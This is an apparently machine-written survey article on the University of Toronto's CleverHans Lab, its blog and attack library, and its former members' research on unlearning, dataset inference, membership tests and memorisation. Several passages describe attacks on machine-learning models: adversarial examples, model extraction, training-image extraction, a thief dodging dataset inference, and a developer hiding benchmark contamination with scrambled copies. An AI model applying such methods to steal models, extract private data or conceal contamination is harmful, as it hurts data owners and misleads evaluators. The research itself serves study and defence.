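# The CleverHans Lab's former members and its influence on machine learning security research

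## The blog, the software library and the Toronto lab, 2016–2023

The CleverHans Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. It studies the security and privacy of machine learning, including how an attacker can make a trained model fail, copy the model or extract private data from it, and how developers can prevent that. Nicolas Papernot, whom the Vector Institute lists as an associate professor of engineering, computer science and law at the university, leads the group. Papernot and Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at OpenAI, had already given the name CleverHans to a software library and a blog in 2016, three years before Papernot had any students in Toronto.

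Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, but he had only learned to read the people around him and failed when he could not see their faces. According to the library's documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the name comes from a talk by Bob Sturm, who had asked whether programs that analyse music were "horses" too. A model may likewise score very well on test data that resemble its training data because some cue happens to accompany the right answer, and then fail when the cue is missing. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, linked this problem to deliberate attacks, which expose models that are right for the wrong reason.

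### The basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The blog's first post, *Breaking things is easy* by Papernot and Goodfellow, uses the standard example, a photograph of a panda. The model recognises the panda until an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice, and then labels the image a gibbon.

Membership inference means testing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, finding that a neighbour's record was in the training data would reveal the neighbour's illness. Such tests rely on memorisation, which means that a model stores training examples closely enough for someone to detect or reproduce them. For example, a phone keyboard that learns from what people type should not suggest one user's private phrase to a stranger.

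Model extraction is copying a model by querying it and training on its answers. A rival might send thousands of pictures to a paid image-recognition service and use the returned labels to train its own model. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, wrote that the attacker usually sees the model's inputs and predictions but nothing inside it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, by Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, distinguished attackers who want a copy that does the task well from those who want one that matches the original on every input, including its mistakes.

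Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation outputs. Take a randomised training procedure M and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

With ε = 0.1, adding one patient's record to a medical dataset can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, so the model reveals very little about that patient. With ε = 0, no record can affect the result, so the model cannot learn anything. Papernot and Goodfellow (2018) also use medical diagnosis as their example in *Privacy and machine learning*.

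### A blog by two people

*Breaking things is easy* appeared on 16 December 2016, when Papernot was a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University. It argued that machine learning had long worked so badly that wrong answers were unsurprising. By 2016, models could outperform people at some tasks on ordinary inputs, but engineers had designed most of them without considering attackers, and even trivial attacks broke them.

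Papernot and Goodfellow sorted the attacks by three standard concerns of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A diagnostic model that leaks patients' records breaches confidentiality, a spam message that gets past a filter breaches integrity, and a confusing roadside object that sends a self-driving car into its fail-safe mode breaches availability. Attackers often don't need access to a model's internals, because they can train a substitute on its answers and develop attacks on the substitute that also work on the original, as Papernot and colleagues had shown in their work on black-box attacks.

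They wrote for researchers already in the field and for people who might join it. The blog published ideas "not yet concrete enough for traditional academic publishing" and news of the library. The first post ended with the hope that better defences would exist by December 2017.

The second post, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, published on 15 February 2017, was less hopeful. In it, Goodfellow and Papernot discussed two defences they had helped develop. Goodfellow and colleagues had made adversarial training computationally practical. In this method, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation, which smooths a model's responses by training it on the probabilities another model produces (95 per cent dog) instead of on hard labels (dog).

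They conceded that both defences work partly by accident, through what they called gradient masking. Most attacks use the model's gradient, the slope that shows which small change to a picture of an airplane raises the probability of "cat". If the model's owner publishes only the word "airplane" and hides the probabilities, the attacker has no slope to follow, but every picture that fooled the model before still fools it. The attacker can train a smooth substitute model, find adversarial examples for it and use them against the original.

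Goodfellow and Papernot gave two reasons why defending a model is harder than attacking it. Finding an adversarial example means solving an optimisation problem for which there are few theoretical tools, so it is hard to prove that a defence rules out all such examples. A model also has to behave well on every possible input, but developers can train and test it on only a tiny fraction of them. They left open whether a full defence is possible. The only encouraging development they saw was differential privacy, whose guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or tries. Most of the blog's later posts concern privacy or the theft and ownership of models, and few concern adversarial examples.

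### The cleverhans library

The library came slightly before the blog. Ecosyste.ms dates its code repository to 15 September 2016. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes the measurement problem the library addressed. If two teams each report that their model withstands most attacks, but each wrote its own attack code, a reader cannot tell whether the better score comes from a more robust model or from weaker attack code.

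The CleverHans library supplied standard versions of adversarial attacks, eleven of them by version 2.1. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the model's error. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input, and is much slower but much stronger. The library also included adversarial training as a defence. It did not include test data, so users had to prepare and report their own.

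If a bug fix changed any benchmark result, Papernot and colleagues treated it as an interface change and raised the library's major version number, so scores from different major versions were not comparable. Version 2.1 came out in June 2018, and by November Papernot was discussing preparations for version 3.0 on the developers' Google Groups mailing list. According to the release notes, collected by the security firm Safety CLI, many attacks had become stronger and 2.x results should not be compared with 3.x results. A model that had looked robust under version 2.1 might not have looked so under 3.0.

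Version 3.1 was the last to support the first generation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Version 4.0.0, still the latest, works with TensorFlow 2, PyTorch and JAX. By then the founders had handed maintenance to the Toronto lab, where Jonas Guan, a doctoral student, was the contact.

The library is dormant, although its documentation still has a line about "continual development". The code last changed on 10 April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms counted no commits (recorded code changes) in the year before its latest survey. The documentation names Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7 as the tested set-up, both years out of date. Goodfellow and Papernot together made about half of the 2,476 commits, so the project depended heavily on two people who had moved on to other work. People still install the library about 1,700 times a month.

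The cleverhans library has no official successor, but other libraries now serve the same purpose. Foolbox, by Jonas Rauber and colleagues, runs attacks on models in the same three frameworks. Rauber also co-authored the cleverhans report. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is broader and covers data poisoning, model extraction and membership inference as well as adversarial examples.

### The move to Toronto

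Papernot earned a PhD at Penn State, spent a year at Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research labs, and began taking students at Toronto in autumn 2019. The first intake included Christopher Choquette-Choo, an undergraduate in engineering science; Lucas Bourtoule, a master's student; Adelin Travers, a doctoral student; and Varun Chandrasekaran, who was visiting from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Papernot's own list of past students and postdocs includes both postdocs who stayed three years and interns who stayed one summer, as well as two people who interned at Google the summer before the Toronto group existed. A lab paper, in the narrower sense, is one written with Papernot while at least one author was a member in Toronto.

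The Toronto group gradually took over the blog. Papernot's name is on all 18 posts listed by the CleverHans Lab, and Goodfellow's is on the first four, the last of which dates from April 2018. From July 2020 onwards, nine of the ten posts have co-authors from the Toronto group. They include Pratyush Maini, who wrote about dataset inference, a way to tell whether a model derives from someone's data, and three of the group's postdocs, Adam Dziedzic, Franziska Boenisch and Ilia Shumailov. The founders had wanted a place for half-formed ideas, but the students mostly explained papers they had finished. For example, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) discusses attacks on proof-of-learning, the group's scheme for logging a training run so that others can check it took place.

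The latest post, *How to prompt LLMs with private data?* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024), is from 2 June 2024 and explains a 2023 paper on keeping the data in a prompt private. The list of posts showed nothing newer in January 2026, so the blog too is dormant. The CleverHans Lab is still active, and in June 2026 it was presenting new work on computer worms driven by AI agents.

### Teaching a model to forget

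The first blog post by students of the Toronto group, *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot, 2020), appeared on 20 July 2020. It presented a method of machine unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen training data from a model that is already trained. The post was based on *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), a paper published in May 2021 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted 77 of 643 submissions. Six students, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo, Hengrui Jia, Travers and Baiwu Zhang, contributed equally to the paper, and Papernot and David Lie, a Toronto professor, were the senior authors. Chandrasekaran later became a professor at Illinois, while Choquette-Choo joined OpenAI and co-wrote a later critique of unlearning.

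Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand that a company erase their data. Removing what a neural network learned from a database row is harder than deleting the row itself. Training takes examples in random order and every update builds on all the earlier ones, so no one can work out a single record's contribution afterwards and subtract it.

Bourtoule and colleagues set a strict standard for unlearning. Because training is random, the same data can produce many models, each with some probability. Unlearning succeeds only if it produces each model with exactly the same probability as training without the record from the start. Differential privacy does not meet that standard because it keeps each record's influence small but never zero. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits the idea of unlearning to Cao and Yang, whose earlier method stores the data's contribution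 as a small number of sums that the operator can update. That method works when the learning algorithm's queries to the data are fixed in advance, which is not the case for deep networks.

Retraining from scratch meets the standard by definition, but it is slow. The Toronto method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), retrains only the part of the system that was trained on the record, starting from the point where the record was introduced.

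If the company has a million records, sharding means it first splits them into ten shards of 100,000, with each record in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each. Isolation means the ten models exchange nothing while they train. In ordinary distributed training they would share their updates, which would spread one record's influence to all ten.

In the slicing step, the company divides each shard's 100,000 records into five slices of 20,000. It trains a model on slice 1 and saves a copy, then continues training it on slices 1 and 2 and saves another, and so on until the model has trained on all five. In the aggregation step, which happens when someone uses the system, all ten models answer and the system returns the most common answer.

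Suppose a person whose record is in slice 4 of shard 7 asks the company to delete it. Nine of the models were not trained on the record and can stay as they are. For shard 7, the company goes back to the copy of the model saved after slice 3 and retrains from there without the record.

With sharding alone, a deletion requires retraining on 99,999 records instead of 999,999, about a tenth of the work. Slicing reduces this further. If training on one slice is one unit of work, the five stages take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, or 15 in all. A deletion from slice 4 requires repeating the last two stages, which takes 9 units. A deletion from slice 1 takes all 15, and one from slice 5 takes only 5. The average is 11, so one deletion takes about as much work as training on 73,000 records instead of a million, between 13 and 14 times less. With R slices, the average share of the work to repeat is 2/3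 + 1/(3R). Slicing can therefore never reduce the work by more than a factor of 1.5 on average, and most of the gain has to come from sharding.

That gain shrinks as deletion requests increase, because they fall in different shards. If the company has N records in S shards and handles K deletions in one batch, it will retrain on N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K records on average. In the example, ten deletions mean retraining on about 65 per cent of the data, and thirty mean retraining on about 96 per cent. Bourtoule and colleagues estimate that the speed-up stops being useful beyond about three requests per shard.

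Their main tests used 20 shards with 50 slices each, and compared SISA with retraining one model on everything:

| Dataset | Deletions | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (250,000 shopping records, 2 classes) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (about 605,000 images of digits, 10 classes) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

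Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The falling speed-ups mostly reflect the number of deletions rather than the difficulty of the tasks. By the formula above, 8 requests spread over 20 shards affect about a third of the data, and 39 requests affect about 86 per cent. On a smaller version of ImageNet, with only four requests, the speed-up was 8.01×.

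SISA loses accuracy on the harder task because each model sees only a twentieth of the data. That still leaves some 3,000 examples of every digit in SVHN, but only about 64 photographs of each kind of object in ImageNet, too few to learn from well. Averaging the models' full probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the average top-5 gap on ImageNet from about 16 points to about 12. Starting from a model already trained on other data helped far more. When Bourtoule and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using ten shards, the top-5 gap fell below one point and the gap in first guesses to about four. However, the guarantee then covers only the data used in the second step, so SISA does not remove the influence of a picture that was in the original training set.

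The method's usefulness depends on how many people ask for their data to be removed. With 20 shards, slicing stopped helping once requests exceeded about 0.003 per cent of the dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues judged this to be enough, since Google's figures on right-to-be-forgotten requests suggested a rate nearer one in a million. Those requests concerned search results, though, and people may ask to be removed from training sets at a different rate. The limit also depends on the number of requests rather than their share of the dataset. At one in a million, a dataset of a billion records would bring a thousand requests, far more than 20 shards can handle in one batch. A company with that much data would need hundreds of shards, which the dataset might well be large enough to support, or would have to process the requests in small groups.

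If an operator can predict who is likely to request deletion, it can reduce retraining by grouping those people's records in a few small shards. Choquette-Choo and colleagues warned that the people most likely to ask may be those the model already serves poorly, and that separating their records could make it serve them even worse.

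## Where former members went, and their university research, 2020–2026

In April 2026, Papernot's homepage listed 54 past students and postdocs. Twelve had been postdocs or graduate students in the group, and the other 42 were undergraduates, interns or visitors, many of whom stayed for a single season. The table sorts all 54 by their role in the group and their current position given on the homepage. "AI companies" means Google, Meta, OpenAI, Cohere and Scale AI.

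| Role in the group | People | Faculty | Doctoral study | AI companies | Other employers | Other study or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdocs | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctoral students | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Master's students | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Visiting students | 9 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interns and assistants | 15 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Undergraduates | 18 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
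| Total | 54 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Some entries on the list are out of date. It still places two researchers at Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, and describes a summer 2020 intern as an undergraduate. The number of former members it shows as students is therefore probably too high.

Of the five former members who are now faculty, Pascale Gourdeau is a lecturer at McGill and the other four are assistant professors. Adam Dziedzic, Franziska Boenisch and Thorsten Eisenhofer work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and Varun Chandrasekaran works at the University of Illinois. Dziedzic spent three years in Toronto as a postdoc and Boenisch spent one. Eisenhofer visited the lab for only a summer and Chandrasekaran for only an autumn.

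### Chandrasekaran, Eisenhofer and Rabanser

Chandrasekaran took his doctorate at Wisconsin under Suman Banerjee and Somesh Jha. Jha had been writing papers with Papernot since before the Toronto group existed. At Illinois, Chandrasekaran teaches computer security, including a course on security and privacy in machine learning, according to the university's Coordinated Science Laboratory. He and Eisenhofer kept working with Papernot after their visits, and in 2025 the three and other colleagues published a paper on unlearning that outsiders can verify.

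Eisenhofer worked on the security of ordinary software before turning to machine learning, and he thinks that researchers too often study models in isolation. Theobald (2026) reports his example of malware detection in *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*. An attacker writes a program, and another component turns it into the numbers that the model reads, but many papers assume that the attacker can set those numbers directly. Changing the numbers is useless unless a working program can produce the new values. Eisenhofer also doubts that anyone can make language models fully reliable, so he wants engineers to design the surrounding system to limit the damage from a successful attack.

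Stephan Rabanser, a doctoral student in the group from 2020 to 2025, worked on selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. He then moved to Princeton as a postdoc with Arvind Narayanan and Matthew Salganik, where he studied a similar question about AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve measures of reliability, including whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with changed conditions, and can identify when it is likely to fail.

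The study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton CITP's *RFC AI Agent Security*. For an earlier set of 12 models, the main result was that capabilities had improved rapidly over 18 months but reliability had barely changed, according to the University of Minnesota's talk announcement, *CSE DSI Machine Learning Seminar with Stephan Rabanser (Princeton)*.

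### SprintML and private prompting

Boenisch and Dziedzic started at CISPA on 1 September 2023 and founded a joint research group, SprintML. Boenisch said in *Our new Faculty* (Koltermann, 2023) that she had meant to stay in Toronto for at least another year. One of her interests is privacy protection that varies from person to person. A hospital that trains a model usually gives all its patients the same level of protection, although some may want much more than others.

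SprintML's early papers continued work from Toronto. Within weeks of launching, SprintML announced four papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them, *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* by Haonan Duan, Dziedzic, Papernot and Boenisch, is also a CleverHans Lab paper and the subject of the CleverHans blog's latest post.

A company can adapt a language model to a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, such as customer complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it. The model's answers can then reveal whose complaints they were. Duan and colleagues gave different private examples to separate copies of the model and had the copies vote on how to label some public texts. Random noise in the vote count hides any one customer's contribution. The labelled public texts then replace the private examples in the prompt. Papernot and colleagues had used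 the same kind of noisy vote in PATE, a method for training classifiers privately that they published before the Toronto group existed.

The group has kept working on privacy in language models. At a 2026 conference, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues presented CISPA research on how well differential privacy protects sensitive data in practice when developers use that data to adapt a model. Boenisch won a European Research Council Starting Grant in 2025. She and Dziedzic ran a hackathon championship for 300 young researchers, with heats in six European cities.

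### Dataset inference for stolen classifiers

Dataset inference, which began as an intern's project, is the clearest case of researchers taking an idea with them when they left Toronto. Pratyush Maini, then a student at IIT Delhi, joined the group for the summer of 2020. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed a way for a company to show that a rival had stolen its model. The usual approach was to train a watermark, a set of odd inputs with prearranged answers, into the model. Watermarks reduce accuracy, and a thief can often weaken them while copying the model. Dataset inference instead relies on the fact that every stolen copy contains information from the victim's training data.

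A classifier divides its inputs into regions, one for each label, and training tends to push the borders between regions away from the training examples. The owner of a private training set can therefore test a suspect model by comparing how far the private examples and similar public examples lie from its borders. If the private examples are clearly further away, the model probably derives from the owner's data.

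The owner can measure this distance without seeing inside the suspect model. The owner changes a picture in small steps in a random direction until the model's label changes, and counts the steps. This is repeated for 30 random directions per picture. A small neural network, trained by the owner on the original model, turns the 30 distances into one score. A t-test then compares the average scores of private and public pictures. The result is either "stolen", at an error rate the owner chose beforehand, or "inconclusive".

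Maini and colleagues used a toy classifier to show why dataset inference, which pools many records, can work when membership inference on a single record fails. Each of the classifier's m training examples has some informative features and D features of pure noise. Training on an example moves it away from the decision boundary by an amount that depends on its own noise, while the other examples shift it at random. For one record, the systematic shift is about √(D/m) times the random scatter. Averaging over k records reduces the scatter and raises the ratio to √(kD/m). With D = 900 and m = 50,000, one record gives a ratio of 0.13, and membership inference is right about 53 per cent of the time. Using all 50,000 records gives a ratio of 30, and dataset inference is right practically every time.

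The method also worked on real image classifiers. Ten private pictures were enough to detect most kinds of theft with 95 per cent confidence, and 50 were enough for 99 per cent. The hardest thefts to detect were those in which the thief used the victim's model only to label other pictures. For an honest model trained on separate data, the test was always inconclusive, with p-values above 0.5. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model is innocent.)

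Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found a gap between that theory and its use. The near-certainty in the toy example requires the owner to reveal the whole private dataset, whereas the practical method reveals ten or fifty records. They calculated the toy test's chance of accusing an honest rival as

1 − Φ(½ √(kD/2m)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the numbers above and ten records, that chance is 44 per cent. With fifty it is still 37 per cent.

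The formula overstates the problem for the practical method. It assumes a fixed cut-off halfway between the averages expected for honest and stolen models, whereas the practical method uses a t-test, which requires a larger difference when there are few records. But when Szyller and colleagues ran the practical method, it still flagged models as stolen, with high confidence, when their training data came from the same source as the owner's but did not overlap with it. Two companies that photograph the same kinds of objects could be in that position. A thief can also escape detection through adversarial training, which evens out the distances to the borders but lowers accuracy by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

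### Dataset inference for language models

In 2022, Dziedzic, Boenisch and others in Toronto extended the method to models that learn from unlabelled data. These models have no boundaries between labels, so the researchers compared the internal representations of training and test examples instead. Language models required a larger change. By then the purpose had also changed, and the method was meant for writers who suspected that a company had trained a model on their work.

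*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) began by showing that existing membership tests for language models did not work. One well-known test, Min-K% Prob, uses the words in a passage that were least predictable to the model. If even those were fairly predictable, the test classifies the passage as training data. Its inventors tested it on Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023, where it ranked a training passage above a new one about 70 per cent of the time. When Maini and colleagues took both kinds of passage from the same period, the figure fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

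They then replaced the training articles with old articles that the model had never seen. The test still told the old articles from the new ones about 70 per cent of the time, so it had been detecting the age of the text.

Their own method starts with two sets of passages, one that the writer suspects the company used and one that the company cannot have used. A novelist might supply published chapters and unpublished drafts. The tester calculates 52 membership scores for each passage, most of them nearly useless alone. Different scores work for different kinds of text, so the tester trains a linear model on half of the passages to find which scores help to separate the two sets. The tester then applies that model to the other half and compares the two sets' average outputs with a t-test. The tester runs this procedure ten times with different random splits and combines the p-values.

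Maini and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models whose training data is public. The data has 20 parts, such as Wikipedia and medical abstracts, each with some passages held back from training. With 1,000 passages, the method detected the training data in all 20 parts at a threshold of p < 0.1, often with p-values below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough. The method produced no false positives when both sets being compared came from the held-back passages.

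A threshold of 0.1 would normally allow one false alarm in ten. This method is stricter because the combined p-value, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀), is never smaller than the largest of the ten, so a single split with a p-value above 0.1 blocks an accusation. The method made no errors in twenty comparisons, but even if those comparisons were independent, that result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent, which is high for evidence in a lawsuit.

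The method also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many companies don't reveal. Maini and colleagues expected a court or another neutral party to obtain access. Others have since tried to use only the text the model produces. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the tester trains the model further on part of the disputed text and measures how much its output changes, since the change is larger for text it had already learned from. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) can fail if the developer used less than half of the disputed dataset.

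### Image generators

At SprintML, Dziedzic and Boenisch applied the idea to images. In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then produce new images from pure noise. Existing membership tests again performed close to guessing. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best of them detected at most 5.57 per cent of the training images.

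CDI combines these tests with three new measurements. One replaces the most important fifth of an image's compressed representation with noise and checks how well the model restores it, because models tend to restore images from their training data better. As with text, the artist supplies published works and comparable unpublished ones, perhaps sketches, and a t-test compares their scores. In the best cases, 70 images were enough for more than 99 per cent confidence. The method still worked when the developer had used only some of the artist's images.

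In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied generators that build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. These generators output a probability for every piece. Developers also train them with and without a label for the picture, and the difference between the two predictions is a strong sign that the picture was in the training data. This signal was consistent enough that the researchers could add up the scores without training a model to weigh them. The table gives their results, including a later correction to their evaluation code.

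| Model | Training images detected, at 1% false alarms | Images needed for dataset inference | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d16 (310 million parameters) | 3.05% | 100 | 0 |
| VAR-d30 (2.1 billion parameters) | 94.57% | 4 | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | 49.80% | 8 | 36 |
| MAR-H | 3.40% | 300 | 5 |
| Diffusion models, most exposed result | 6.38% | at least 200 | not tested |

To extract an image, Kowalczuk and colleagues gave the generator the beginning of a training picture and let it complete the rest. They needed 5,000 attempts per model, whereas earlier researchers had generated 175 million images to find 50 copies in a diffusion model. The same procedure produced no copies of pictures outside the training data.

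The comparison between the two kinds of generator is slightly uneven, because each faced attacks designed for it and the largest VAR model is more than twice the size of the diffusion models in the earlier extraction work. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore also ran one simple attack on both kinds. The attack did better than guessing on the piece-by-piece generators but failed on the diffusion models, so some of the difference seems to come from the design. MAR, which contains a small diffusion model, leaked far less than the other two families.

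### Whether such tests can prove anything

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object to using membership tests as evidence in court. They argue that an accuser has to show that the test would rarely accuse a model that had not used the data, which would require versions of the model trained without it. Outsiders can't produce these versions because they don't know what else was in the training set, and retraining a large model costs too much.

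Dataset inference uses the unpublished works as a substitute for the missing model. A model that has seen neither the published nor the unpublished works should score them alike, provided the two sets are similar. In the Pythia experiments they were, because the dataset's creators had split the passages at random. A novelist's discarded drafts may well differ from the published chapters in style and polish, and the test can then wrongly indicate that a company trained on the book. Maini and colleagues had shown with Wikipedia how easily this happens. The absence of false positives on Pythia is therefore weak evidence of the error rate in a real dispute.

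Researchers have since tried to remove the need for unpublished material. In 2025, Bihe Zhao, Maini, Boenisch and Dziedzic proposed replacing it with synthetic text, and *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) presents a method meant to work without a comparison set. These methods would help writers who have no drafts, but they don't provide a version of the model trained without the disputed data, so Zhang and colleagues' main objection still applies.

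Dubiński and colleagues developed CDI to test collections of images because tests on single images were too weak. CISPA's publicity went further than the research when Koltermann (2025) wrote, in *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used to train*, that CDI can "prove" whether a developer used specific images.

Zhang and colleagues do accept three kinds of evidence: test records that the owner planted in the data beforehand, watermarks in the data, and training data extracted from the model. By that standard, the 698 pictures from VAR-d30 are better evidence than any of the p-values.

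### Maini at Carnegie Mellon and DatologyAI

After the internship, Maini began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Zico Kolter and Zachary Lipton and became a founding member of DatologyAI, a start-up that selects and improves training data. Maini's homepage still listed both positions in April 2026.

In 2024 Maini and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published TOFU, a benchmark for machine unlearning in language models. It consists of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. A tester trains a model on all of them, uses an unlearning method to remove some, and compares the result with a model trained without the removed authors. Zhang and colleagues say this comparison is impossible in a real dispute. TOFU makes it possible because a model cannot have learned about invented authors anywhere else. None of the unlearning methods in the original study worked well. SISA, the Toronto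 group's method, avoids this problem by retraining, but retraining is much more expensive for a large language model.

Maini's other work concerns what data developers should train models on. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages, for example as questions and answers, and found that training on the rewritten text was significantly more efficient, according to Maini's summary. Another 2024 paper found that how heavily developers should filter web data depends on how much computing power they have. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses training data to shape a model's behaviour. Developers usually add safety training near the end, after the model has learned from harmful text, but Maini and colleagues built it into the first and longest stage.

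## Former members at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a security start-up, 2022–2026

Maini, Dziedzic and Boenisch mostly tested models from the outside for traces of people's data. Two other former members, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Ilia Shumailov, worked on related problems at companies that build the models.

As an undergraduate in the group, Choquette-Choo co-wrote *Machine Unlearning* and lab papers on proof-of-learning, watermarks as a defence against model extraction, and private collaborative learning. He then went to Google as an AI resident and stayed as a research scientist. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he led privacy and security evaluations for Google's frontier models and now works on OpenAI's Alignment team. On his personal page from his time at Google, he says his work "directly enabled" the release of several language models, including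 Gemini, Gemma and the one in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard.

### Measuring memorisation by extraction

To test whether a model has memorised a text, a researcher can give it the first half and compare its continuation with the second. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model received the first 25 tokens, always chose the most likely next token, and passed only if its next 25 tokens all matched the original. A model with a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly would match all 25 about once in 33 million attempts, so a match on ordinary prose is unlikely to be luck.

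Liu and colleagues call such a match a completion. It becomes an extraction only when someone confirms that the passage was in the training data. Developers usually check this by looking for shared runs of text. Meta looked for runs of eight shared tokens when it checked Llama 3's training data for test questions, and OpenAI looked for runs of 50 shared characters when it checked GPT-4's.

The researchers tested whether deleting a passage from the training data stops a model from completing it. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then prompted them with the first 50 tokens of every page. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of them, trained new models from scratch and repeated the test. The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages.

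Most of the surviving passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data. One came from a genealogy site's page on the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family, and the site has the same page for the Ragsdales. In every case the researchers looked up, they found a near-copy that the filter had missed. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch sharing five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, removed about 31 per cent of the training data. About 1 per cent of the passages survived even this filter, many of them simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model, OLMo-2-1B, many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

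In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make a model complete a text without showing it any passage long enough to count as overlap. They took recent texts, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at random, and in others they changed the case of letters, which changes how a model divides the text into tokens. After brief training on copies with half the tokens replaced, even a model of 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original word for word. Cutting the text into short chunks worked much less well. Larger models generally did better.

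These results weaken the case for defining membership by shared runs of text. A dishonest developer could train a model on scrambled exam questions and truthfully report no overlap with the exam. A completion is still good evidence that the training data contained the passage or something very close to it, because the researchers found no natural case of a model inventing a long, distinctive text. It is weaker evidence about which document the developer used, since a newspaper whose article appears in a model's output may find that the developer trained on other sites' copies.

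Ken Liu and colleagues wrote the paper after Choquette-Choo had left the lab. It continues the lab's work on membership but is not a lab paper, because Liu was an intern at Google DeepMind and Papernot, a co-author, had a Google affiliation.

### The critique of unlearning

The first experiment also matters for machine unlearning. The retrained models met SISA's strict standard exactly and still reproduced many of the deleted passages.

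*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why this should be expected. The paper has more than 30 authors from computer science, law and policy. It was published at NeurIPS in 2025, and an extended version followed. Choquette-Choo is one of eight joint first authors, and Shumailov and Papernot are co-authors. All three signed as Google DeepMind researchers, so this work too came after the lab.

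Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that people often combine as "unlearning". Removal means that a piece of training data no longer affects the model's parameters. Suppression means that the model, or the system around it, no longer produces certain outputs. An output filter can suppress a person's phone number while the model still stores it, which may not satisfy a law that requires deletion. The model may also still produce the number after a developer removes every copy of it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like.

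Someone must also decide what to remove. A developer can delete the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman that it finds, but the data may still contain photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue would probably work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes. Retraining can only leave out particular records, but the concept of Spiderman is spread over many of them.

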